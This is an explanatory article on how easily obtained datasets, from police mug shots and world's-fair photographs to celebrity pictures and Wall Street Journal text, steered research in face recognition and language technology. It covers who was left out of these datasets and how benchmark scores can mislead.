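# How convenience datasets steered the direction of AI research

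## What is a convenience dataset, and how can it steer research?

A convenience dataset is a collection of examples that researchers use to train or test an AI system mainly because it already existed or cost little to gather. Researchers have used police photographs, newspaper archives, pictures from the web and copies of whole websites in this way, though the people who first kept them usually had other purposes. A system that learns from examples depends heavily on which examples it gets, and its builders judge it by its score on further examples, usually from the same source. An archive can therefore affect what researchers attempt and which methods look good. It can also leave the system poor at handling whatever was rare in the archive.

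### Learning from examples

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the Perceptron, a machine with 400 photosensors that sorted pictures of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. Hardt and Recht describe how it worked in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021). The machine multiplied each pixel by a number, its weight, and added up the results. A positive sum meant one class and anything else meant the other. The pixels of a picture form a list x, the weights form a list w, and the right answer y is +1 or −1. Whenever the sum w·x gave the wrong class, the machine learned by replacing w with w + yx, which moves the sum for that picture towards the correct side. If some set of weights can sort all the training pictures, this procedure reaches one after a limited number of mistakes. A more general form of the same rule adjusts the billions of weights in the many layers of present-day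 networks, so nobody has to write down what a letter or a face looks like.

A system can get every training example right by memorising it, so researchers train it on one set of examples, the training set, and score it on another that it has not seen, the test set. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned the capital letters and digits of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all. Soon after, Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs, asked for the punch cards that held the scans. He trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may have been the first such split. His method got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got 41.7% wrong. The two figures are comparable because both methods were scored in the same way on the same characters. Researchers now call a shared test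 set with a fixed scoring rule a benchmark.

A test score holds only for material like the test set. Bledsoe's ten test writers were new to his system, but their samples came from the same batch of cards as those of the other forty. If a whole batch is unusual, its training and test parts are unusual in the same way, so the score won't reveal this.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models learn on the same principle, but the text itself supplies the right answer. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out, this meant people no longer had to label training data by hand, and companies soon scraped whatever they could find on the internet.

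Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in the order *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Then developers show it pairs of answers, marking the one people preferred. Finally, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, for instance by running tests on code, and the result serves as a verifiable reward.

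The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the Olmo recipe at 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. No staff of writers could produce trillions of words to order, so pretraining depends heavily on text that people wrote for other reasons. When developers need only a few million answers, they can choose between collecting what exists and making what they want.

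### Found data and made data

The term comes from statistics, where a convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as shoppers who pass an interviewer in a mall. Convenience sampling is quick and sometimes the only option, but people in a mall on a weekday morning differ from people who aren't there. Similarly, a convenience dataset consists of data that is easy to obtain, which may not represent the population or task a system is meant for. The opposite is a purpose-built dataset, whose makers choose and collect its contents to represent a stated task or population.

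"Convenience dataset" is an analyst's label that the builders seldom used; they talked about usefulness. David Aha began the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public store of mostly small datasets, as a doctoral student in 1987. Hardt and Recht report that he wanted the data for research and thought it ridiculous that the field had not already set up such "a useful service". The makers of MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, recommended it on their website to people who wanted to try out methods "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". A data scientist quoted in *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) spoke more bluntly: "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

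Published descriptions of a dataset often do not show which kind it is. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) examined how recent dataset papers use the idea of a representative sample. Some papers assert without argument that their data are representative. Others do not address the question, and later users may then assume that the data are representative. Calling a dataset convenient is therefore a claim about why people adopted it, and the evidence for that is often indirect.

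Most real datasets combine planning with convenience. TIMIT, a corpus of recorded American speech from the late 1980s, grew out of a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA and involved a good deal of planning. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the subject, reports that the corpus contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers across eight dialect regions. But the speakers were mainly employees of Texas Instruments, one of the two institutions behind the corpus. Seventy per cent were men, 578 were White and 26 were Black. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the disc. ImageNet, the picture collection at the centre of computer vision in the 2010s, likewise combined a planned scheme of categories with photographs from web searches.

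Data collected for one person's specific purpose can also become a convenience dataset for others. Highleyman collected characters to compare recognition techniques. The researchers who later paid for copying and postage presumably wanted his data because the work of collecting it was already done.

### Five ways that data can steer a field

Data can limit which tasks researchers can pose and what a trained model can learn. It can also determine which categories count, change which methods score well, and set who and what the examples represent.

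A dataset first influences which tasks researchers work on, because it usually contains a question as well as the material. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings that its subscribers had given to 17,770 films, and offered a million dollars for better predictions of the missing ones. The task, filling in a large, mostly empty table, became so popular that people sometimes call it the Netflix problem. Contestants needed no knowledge of film. *Datasets* suggests that such knowledge might have been essential if the company had asked for explanations, or had emphasised good predictions for subscribers with few ratings. A dataset can also make a doubtful task seem respectable. In 2020 the organisers of a German competition asked for systems that would use students' short written answers to reproduce a ranking of those students by IQ score and grades. Paullada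 and colleagues object that setting the task at all suggested that such answers contain enough information to predict an IQ score, and that the score is a valid thing to measure about a person.

A dataset's categories are easy to overlook because they come as column headings. Researchers who study fairness have relied heavily on Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census database, because few other public datasets record race and gender. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In 1994 almost all the Black people and almost all the women in the data earned less, so a program can score well on them by answering "less" nearly every time. A standard statistical model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups. The choice of cutoff caused this reversal, which then affected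 everyone who used the dataset.

The choice of dataset can affect which methods look best and which ones researchers pursue. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, to rank the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. An older and more consequential case involves neural networks in the 1990s. A rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well on the handwritten digits of that time, and according to *Datasets* this was one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks showed a clear advantage later, on bigger and more varied data.

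In image recognition, however, changing the dataset did not change the ranking of methods. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that is similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the leading designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports. This is compatible with the result from Dehghani and colleagues, because they changed the mix of tasks, while ImageNot changed only the pictures used for the same task. The choice of method therefore probably depends less on the particular pictures than on the decision to work on labelled pictures at all. Scale may matter too, as the example of the digits suggests.

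Representation affects the finished system directly, but it also affects the researchers, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that 95% of a test set comes from group A and 5% from group B, and that a system errs on 2% of the examples from A and 30% of those from B. The total error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%.

One team halves the error for A, from 2% to 1%, which lowers the total error by 0.95 percentage points. Another team halves the error for B, from 30% to 15%, which lowers the total by only 0.75 points. The first team ranks higher, although the average member of B gained fifteen times as much from the second team's work as the average member of A gained from the first's. This can happen even if neither team has any view about B. The second team would rank higher if B made up more than one sixteenth of the test set.

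Convenience is only partly to blame here. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish two meanings of "representative sample". It can be a miniature, with every group in its true proportion, or it can provide coverage, with examples of every group that matters, whatever its share. If B is 5% of the population, a perfect miniature favors work on A just as the convenient test set does, and researchers who care about B have to report its error separately. But if B makes up 20% of the people who will use the system, the true error is 7.6%. Halving the error on B would lower that by 3 percentage points, while halving the error on A would lower it by only 0.8. The convenient test set then understates the error by more than half and ranks the wrong team first.

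A model learns the patterns in its training data, including false ones. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 tables of data in *INCONVENIENT*. They treated each full table as the population and picked training rows that exaggerated, weakened or reversed the link between some feature and the outcome. Then they measured the convenience sample gap, which is the score of a model trained on a random sample minus the score of the same kind of model trained on the skewed sample, with both tested on the population. Average losses ran from 20% to 29% when the models sorted cases into classes and from 53% to 82% when they predicted quantities. These losses are higher than typical because the researchers discarded every skewed sample that did little harm.

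Their reasoning about why the damage goes unnoticed applies more widely. The rows that a researcher holds back for checking come from the same skewed sample, so they don't reveal the skew. Reweighting can repair some skews. For example, a hospital that sees too many old patients can count each young one more heavily. But if a hospital sees smokers only after they have fallen ill, it can't tell from its own records how often smokers stay well, however it reweights them. The correction has to come from outside the data. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to pick out the five most distorted features from general knowledge. It did better than the sample could alone, finding 37.4% of them, compared with 16.8% for guessing.

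### Enabling and steering

Some datasets enable research that could not otherwise have been done. In the mid-1980s many American agencies hesitated to fund AI research, which had promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed shared speech data and regular tests, and funding resumed because funders could now measure progress. A dataset steers research when it leads researchers to do one thing instead of another that was also open to them. The same dataset can do both. Researchers who at first objected to Wayne's twice-yearly tests were soon evaluating themselves every hour, as their colleague Kenneth Ward Church recalled.

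Showing that a dataset steered research requires knowing what researchers would have done without it, which is rarely recorded. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, made this comparison in a laboratory game. Players chose among five projects of unknown value over two rounds, and everyone saw the first-round results before choosing again. Some groups learned the value of one project in advance. When that project was middling, group earnings fell by 5% and the chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56%. Each player finds a sure, decent payoff more attractive than a gamble, so fewer players explore and the group learns less. Knowing the value of one project helped when it was the best kind and made no significant difference when it was poor.

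The same researchers found this pattern in genetics. Diseases for which early work had turned up a promising but second-rate gene were 16 percentage points less likely to see a major breakthrough after 2000 than diseases whose early leads were all weak. To test whether the early data caused this, the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice, because those are cheaper to study.

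The analogy with AI is loose. Players in the game learned a project's true value, whereas a ready-made dataset mostly makes one line of work easier and reveals little about the alternatives. A dataset also doesn't attract researchers just by existing. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) counts 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets between 2012 and 2026, and a few of them received the great majority of the citations.

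## What did early face photographs let researchers attempt, and whom did they leave out?

To recognise a person in a photograph, a program needs at least one other photograph of the same person with a name attached. In the 1960s, police forces were among the few institutions with many such pictures, because they photograph the people they arrest, some of them several times. Researchers later used photographs of visitors at a fair, photographs from psychology laboratories and visa offices, news photographs, and celebrity pictures from the web. Each source made some tasks easy and covered a particular set of people.

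### Bledsoe's book of mug shots

Woody Bledsoe, who had tested his character reader on Highleyman's punch cards, left Sandia in 1960 and founded Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California, with two colleagues. Most of the firm's work came from the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies. In January 1963, his *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) proposed the simplified problem of naming a person from a sharp photograph when every picture shows the face from the same angle. He addressed the proposal to the King-Hurley Research Group, which journalists later identified as a CIA front. His March 1964 report considered pictures taken from several angles and in different lighting, and concluded that recognising a large number of people by machine was "beyond the state of the art". Before anyone had a working system, one of the report's four proposed approaches would have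 narrowed the search by sorting faces by sex, and then by whether they were "Oriental" or not.

In 1964 and 1965 Bledsoe, Helen Chan and Charles Bisson divided the work of matching faces between a person and a computer. An operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the hairline. The computer calculated 20 distances from these points, including the width of the mouth, compared them with those stored for every face on file, and returned the closest records. Operators marked about 40 pictures an hour, according to the University of Texas' *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*, so a file of 2,000 faces would have taken about 50 hours.

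Success was scored by dividing the length of the returned list by the size of the file, so lower was better. If the right person is on a list of 20 names from a file of 2,000, the score is 1%. This measure suits a detective who plans to look through the list anyway, but it would be a poor measure for a door lock, which has to accept or refuse one person.

Distances between facial features in a photograph change when the head turns, so Bledsoe's program estimated how far each head was turned or tilted and calculated what the distances would have been from the front. This calculation required the three-dimensional shape of the head. Bledsoe had only photographs, so he used a "standard head" based on measurements of seven real ones. Seven heads can't cover the range of human head shapes, so the correction presumably worked less well for people whose heads were shaped differently from those seven.

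Later accounts usually say that Bledsoe worked with police photographs, but this is uncertain. The University of Texas only compares his file to mug shots, calling it "in effect, a book of mug shots". *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) says he used an actual book of mug shots, and *FRT in 'Bloom'* (Taylor, 2024) says he compared new photographs with 2,000 police pictures. Yet the university places the experiments on more than 2,000 photographs at the Stanford Research Institute, where Peter Hart continued the work after Bledsoe left the firm in 1966, and where the computer consistently beat people at the same task. The problem clearly came from searching mug-shot books, but the photographs may or may not have come from one.

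The police connection is clearer in New York, where a state agency building a computer system for police and courts to share records recruited Bledsoe to work on what it called the "mug-file problem". Taylor reports that Bledsoe's method never identified faces automatically in that system, though it helped to standardise mug shots for computer files. A federal law enforcement grant supported the agency's research on describing people's appearance, published as the New York State Identification and Intelligence System's *A New Personal Appearance Methodology Study*. The Justice Department later paid a team of psychologists and engineers to search mug files with sketches made from witnesses' descriptions.

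Bledsoe had meanwhile run into the problem of unrepresentative samples in a commercial job. *McCall's* magazine wanted a computer to read its subscribers' addresses, which it printed from punched metal plates. His program met the agreed error limit on the samples the magazine supplied but failed on the real addresses. The magazine had been reusing plates from cancelled subscriptions, punching new addresses over the old ones, and the remains of the old letters caused the errors.

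### Visitors to a world's fair

For some years a person still had to describe or mark the face. At Bell Labs, an operator described a photograph using ten or fewer features, such as long ears or wide-set eyes, while the computer narrowed down a file of 255 faces (Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk, 1972, *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification*). An earlier program by a researcher named Kelly took its own measurements, but it distinguished only about ten people, and it used pictures of the whole body, so height and shoulder width helped.

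Kanade's program, described in *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (1973), worked from the face alone, without an operator, and he tested it on more than 800 photographs. No earlier face program had been tested on such varied pictures, and he owed most of that variety to luck. At the 1970 World's Fair in Osaka, an attraction called "Computer Physiognomy" photographed visitors and told them which famous person's face type they matched. The organisers kept the pictures, and Kanade used 688 of them in his thesis at Kyoto University. He thanked the "hundreds of people" whose faces had "supplied indispensable data".

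Kanade's program first turned the photograph into something like a line drawing by marking each point where the brightness differed greatly from that of the surrounding points. Short routines then each searched the drawing for one part of the face, guided by a built-in model of how the parts are arranged. If a routine found nothing plausible, the program identified which earlier step had probably gone wrong, changed a setting and tried that step again. Kanade credited this backtracking for the program's success, because faces vary too much for a fixed sequence of steps.

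It located the features correctly in 608 of 670 plain full faces (91%), but in only 2 of 77 faces with glasses and none of the 27 with beards and the like.

The convenient data did include these people. Glasses wearers made up a tenth of the three groups, which is why their failures could be counted. The program failed because its model of a face didn't allow for frames around the eyes or hair over the chin. Glasses accounted for 75 of the 164 failures and plain faces for only 62, so a version that coped with glasses would have raised the total score more than one that handled plain faces perfectly. This reverses the earlier calculation, in which the total score favoured work on the majority. Glasses were probably just hard to handle with the methods of 1973, and Kanade at least reported the groups separately.

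The fair's pictures also limited the research because a visitor normally sat for the camera once. The collection was good for locating features but of little use for identifying people, which takes two pictures of each person. To test identification, Kanade used a separate set of 20 people, 17 of them men, with two photographs each. The program matched 15 of the 20 correctly, while guessing would have matched about one. Its measurements were nearly as good as those of a person marking the same points. But with only three women, the test could not show whether the method worked as well for women as for men.

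### Posed emotions

In 1976 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published *Pictures of Facial Affect*, a set of 110 black-and-white photographs of people posing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise, disgust or a neutral face. They made it for experiments on how people judge expressions. Raji and Fried found that most programs for inferring traits from faces date from after 2014, except those for inferring emotion, which came earlier because computer scientists could use existing test pictures from psychology.

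Ekman held that there are a few basic emotions, each with an expression that people everywhere recognise. The makers of the pictures chose poses to match the facial movements his theory assigned to each emotion, so a program that sorts the pictures well has learned to tell the poses apart, but it may still be wrong about what anyone feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as when concentrating. Defenders of basic emotions reply that people often hide what they feel, so a low rate does not disprove the link. Even if they are right, a program that has only the face to go on would still struggle to detect a hidden emotion.

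No police force or intelligence agency was needed to send research this way. The pictures were ready, and their labels looked like right answers.

### Buying photographs, and borrowing them from the state

By the early 1990s most papers on face recognition reported accuracy above 95%, but usually on the researchers' own pictures of fewer than 50 people, so nobody could compare the methods. The US government responded with FERET (Face Recognition Technology), a programme that collected photographs and tested researchers' software on them. It held 15 photography sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, and the collection grew to 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. Raji and Fried put the cost at $6.5 million, about $5,400 a person. Researchers received one part of the collection to develop their methods, and the organisers held back another for the tests.

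FERET was a dataset built specifically for security uses. According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored the tests. *Face Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement Applications* (Wilson, Barnes and colleagues, 1994), a NIST report from the same years, covered uses from matching mug shots to searching surveillance video. FERET's photo sessions used much the same set-up each time, which made comparison easy but meant that the pictures varied less than scenes on a street or in an airport. Raji and Fried report that when companies began to sell face recognition around 2000, a scarf, a pair of glasses, or a small change in lighting or pose could defeat it.

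Researchers could also get mug shots. NIST told The Markup (2023) that the FBI gave it a collection in the 1990s to "support research in mugshot identification", after confirming that everyone pictured was dead. US privacy law mostly protects the living, which presumably made the pictures easier to release. NIST's description lists 1,495 men and 78 women. The FBI said they all had criminal records, but when The Markup asked whether this meant a conviction or only an arrest, NIST referred the question to the FBI.

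The tests then needed more pictures than a photographer could collect. In 2000 NIST gave companies 13,872 pictures and had them compare each one with all the others, more than 192 million comparisons. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that the next round, in 2002, was held under a mandate in the USA Patriot Act. NIST used 121,589 pictures of 37,437 people for it. Raji and Fried trace data in this series of tests to the State Department's archive of visa applications from Mexico. Officials had taken those pictures to process visas, so a carefully designed government test again relied on photographs that already existed for another purpose. The companies' systems recognised men more easily than women.

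### News photographs and celebrities

In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of just over 13,000 news photographs from the web. "In the wild" meant that nobody had controlled the pose, lighting or expression. The names came from the captions, and an automatic detector found the faces, so the collection left out any face the detector missed.

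Published descriptions of Labeled Faces in the Wild disagree about how many people it contains. The usual figure is 5,749, which includes everyone, but Raji and Fried give 1,680, which includes only people with at least two pictures. The difference matters because the benchmark tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. The 4,069 people with only one picture, 71% of the total, can appear only in pairs that show two different people. President George W. Bush has 530 pictures.

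Labeled Faces in the Wild shows people whom news agencies photographed in the early 2000s. Hu Han and Anil Jain later estimated that 77.5% of them were male and 83.5% were White. The collection's website later carried a warning that it has few children, no babies and very few people over 80.

The benchmark nevertheless made a hard problem measurable. For several years researchers struggled with uncontrolled pictures. Then in 2014 Facebook presented DeepFace, a neural network trained on four million profile photographs of more than 4,000 people. It judged 97.35% of the benchmark's 6,000 test pairs correctly, making 27% fewer errors than the best earlier system. People scored 97.53%. The advance depended on both the method and the private photographs, which no university could have gathered from its own students.

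Universities and other companies turned to celebrities, because a search engine returns many pictures for a famous name and the name serves as the label. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, held about ten million pictures of roughly 100,000 people. Microsoft had not asked for their consent, and some were not famous but simply had several pictures online. The artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* found journalists and privacy campaigners in the set. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, but Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan showed in 2021 that copies and derived datasets were still in use.

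Once the pictures had been collected, researchers could easily add more labels. CelebA, a celebrity collection from 2015, records whether each face has each of 40 attributes, including "chubby", "big lips" and "attractive". Anyone who downloads it can train a program in an afternoon to predict attractiveness. Raji and Fried object that nobody can apply such a label consistently, and that researchers testing these systems rarely ask whether the task makes sense.

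A survey of 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 covers about 145 million pictures of 17.7 million people. Most of the people, 14.4 million, are in a NIST test collection drawn from government files, and more than a third of the pictures, 50 million, are in a celebrity dataset called Celeb 500k.

### Who got the errors

Whether a system trained on such pictures fails for the people who are rare in them has to be tested separately. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), using 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These pictures were also easy to get from the web, but the researchers chose the countries to balance light and dark skin and women and men. (Others have since built face collections for such tests with the consent of the people pictured.) Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each portrait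 by gender and skin type and ran it through three commercial programs that classify a person's gender. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall but wrong for one in five darker-skinned women. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern. Face++, a Chinese product, did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but badly on darker-skinned women.

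The test could not show why the programs failed, since the companies' training data were private. A repeat test published in 2019 provides better evidence. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 17% at IBM and 4.1% at Face++. Amazon's program, which the original study had not tested, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training and test data and also improved the program, so the data cannot explain all of its progress. But such quick improvement makes it unlikely that darker faces are inherently too hard for the technology.

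In 2019 NIST tested programs that recognise people, a different task from guessing gender. It ran 189 programs on 18 million pictures of 8.5 million people, taken from mug shots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. False negatives, where a program fails to match two pictures of the same person, varied fairly little between groups when the pictures were good. False positives, where it matches pictures of different people, often varied by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and women had more of them than men. The most accurate programs showed much smaller differences.

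In that study, several programs from China did not have the high false positive rate for East Asian faces that was common elsewhere. Their developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on. NIST could not confirm this because it did not have access to the training data, but cameras or lighting alone would not easily explain the difference, since all the programs received the same pictures.

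More data about a group does not always protect its members. A face recognition system learns from a training set of photographs, then searches a file of photographs of known people. The chance of a false match tends to rise when a group is rare in the training set, and it also rises when the group is common in the searched file, because each additional similar face is another opportunity for error. A group that the police arrest often can therefore be missing from the celebrity pictures a program learned from but common in the mug shots it searches.

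The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to false matches as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better training data would not have fixed the police's failure to act on that evidence.

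Raji and Fried contrast the 0.2% failure rate that NIST announced in 2018 with a report that 81% of the suspects flagged by the London police's face recognition system were the wrong people. They treat the contrast as a sign that benchmarks miss real conditions, which is partly right, but the two percentages measure different things. The 81% is a share of the people flagged, not of everyone scanned. Suppose a system scans 100,000 passers-by, 20 of whom are wanted, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It produces about 100 false alerts and at most 20 true ones, so at least 83% of its alerts are wrong even though it correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people. With so few wanted people in the crowd, a system with that error rate would produce mostly false alerts even if its training set were perfectly representative.

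### Did the funders set the task?

There is a good case that convenience had little to do with the choice of problem. A CIA front received Bledsoe's proposal, the Justice Department paid for work on mug files, and a counterdrug office sponsored FERET. *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* traces FERET's origins to the American war on drugs. Raji and Fried likewise find that a dataset's creators and funders strongly influence its tasks. FERET is the best evidence for this, because the Defense Department wanted face recognition, found no suitable collection and spent millions making one instead of choosing a problem that available data could serve.

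The early cases can't separate the two explanations, though. Police forces keep mug shots to identify people, so the archive and the funder's aim have the same origin. Cases without such a funder are more informative. Kanade studied how to locate features on hundreds of faces but could attempt identification on only 20 people, about what one would expect from the supply of pictures. The emotion researchers took their categories from psychology. Labeled Faces in the Wild used photographs from the web to give academics a harder version of the recognition problem and a way to score it. These cases suggest that available pictures can shape the details of a task, and sometimes its categories, even when no security agency is involved.

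Even well-funded projects chose whom to show partly by convenience. In 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a face recognition challenge with NIST. The agency could presumably have afforded another collection like FERET, but the organisers gathered pictures of celebrities and internet personalities from the web. They excluded people who appeared in the popular training sets and sought people from a wider range of countries than earlier collections had covered. Even so, Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in the first version had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

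## Why did language technology grow up on newspapers and parliamentary records?

Programs that process language learn from text, and before the web spread in the 1990s, little text was machine-readable. Newspapers had some because they set their pages by computer, and the Canadian parliament had some because the law required it to keep its proceedings in both English and French. Researchers working on speech recognition, grammar and translation therefore built many of their systems from business news and political debates, and they used the Bible for hundreds of smaller languages.

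### Counting words at IBM

IBM took up speech recognition partly because it feared that its customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and it expected speech recognition to use much more. Jelinek, who took charge of the company's speech group in 1972, gives this account in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009).

Frederick Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and he treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, and the machine receives only a sound signal A. It should pick the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule, that is the W with the largest product

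P(A|W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anyone would say W. Jelinek's group called a formula for the second factor a language model, and the term is still used.

At first the group needed no text to work out P(W), the probability of a sentence, because its test sentences came from an artificial grammar that gave the exact probability of each one. Volunteers in a soundproof room read aloud sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the group moved on to real English, using sentences from IBM's internal correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nobody knew P(W) for real English, and Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did.

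John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, suggested counting instead. The group assumed that the probability of a word depends only on the two words before it, and estimated that probability from text. If "the new" occurs 500 times and "code" follows it 30 times, the probability of "code" after "the new" is 30/500, or 6%. Multiplying these estimates for each word in a sentence gives P(W).

To see the weakness of this method, suppose the text is a million words of office letters, and a user dictates a sentence containing "the new coat". The sound fits "coat" 20 times as well as "code". The letters contain "new coat" now and then, usually before "of paint", but never "the new coat".

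| Share of occurrences | "coat" | "code" |
|---|---|---|
| After "the new" (500 places) | 0% | 6% |
| After "new" (2,000 places) | 1% | 3% |
| Anywhere (1,000,000 places) | 0.02% | 0.1% |

On the three-word counts alone, "coat" scores 20 × 0% = 0 and "code" scores 1 × 6% = 6%. The machine would write "code" however clearly the user spoke, because multiplying by 0% always gives "coat" a score of zero.

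IBM's remedy, called smoothing, was to blend the three-word frequency f with the frequencies of shorter sequences, which are less often zero:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate for "coat" is 0 + 0.3% + 0.002%, or about 0.3%, and the estimate for "code" is 3.6% + 0.9% + 0.01%, or about 4.5%. When each estimate is multiplied by the evidence from the sound, "coat" now scores higher, at 6.0% against 4.5%.

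The machine still writes "coat" only if the sound favours it over "code" by about 15 to 1. At 10 to 1, it would write "code". A user who talks about clothes has to speak more clearly than one who talks about software, only because of what IBM's employees wrote to each other.

### The search for text

Smoothing limits the damage from missing phrases, but only more text can supply them, and no realistic amount will supply them all. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes a translation system for which IBM later counted word triples. The text contained 75.3 million different triples, and 53.7 million of them (71%) occurred only once. Another text of the same size would have contained many millions of triples that the first lacked.

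The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science associates the work of IBM's speech group with the slogan "There's no data like more data." Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) lists some of the texts the group tried, including technical manuals, children's novels, laser patents and books for the blind. The group's largest find was a set of witness depositions from the antitrust suit that the US government had brought against IBM in 1969. The company employed a large staff to copy the depositions onto punch cards, and by the mid-1980s they amounted to about 100 million words.

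Jelinek also wanted sentences with their grammar marked. In 1987 IBM commissioned Lancaster University to parse English text by hand, marking which words form phrases and how the phrases fit together. Jelinek preferred quantity to quality and ordinary native speakers to linguists, and expected the annotators' mistakes to cancel out. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that all the annotators make.

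In the same year he went to DARPA and argued that the United States needed a large public corpus. He proposed that a university host it rather than IBM, because owners of text would have asked so rich a company for "immoderate sums". According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Overview*, Charles Wayne, who had introduced DARPA's regular speech tests, called for bids, and the University of Pennsylvania won. The consortium opened there in 1992. DARPA provided the initial funding on condition that the consortium support itself within five years (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2013).

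The founders of the Linguistic Data Consortium wanted to stop data from dividing the field into rich and poor. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1993 statement that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough data, and that researchers at universities and small firms risked being "frozen out". Members of the consortium pay a yearly fee and receive every corpus released that year. The arrangement has lasted, and in December 2025 the consortium announced its 1000th corpus (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2026).

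The Linguistic Data Consortium can share only what the owners of the text allow. When the supplier of *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* withdrew it in 2024, the consortium had to withdraw three other corpora that contained parts of it.

### How the *Wall Street Journal* became standard English

In 1991 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, released a disc of text for research. It held scientific abstracts from the US Department of Energy, an English dictionary and *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987 to 1989, provided by the paper's publisher, Dow Jones. Outsiders could buy the disc for $250, according to its Linguistic Data Consortium catalogue entry, *ACL/DCI* (1993). Researchers soon used the newspaper articles, about 30 million words, for several kinds of research.

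For research on dictation, DARPA had people read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. Paul and Baker (1992) describe the result as the agency's first general-purpose English corpus with a large vocabulary, containing 400 hours of speech and 47 million words of text. A second instalment, *CSR-II (WSJ1) Complete* (Linguistic Data Consortium, 1994), added some spontaneous dictation, but the speakers were journalists.

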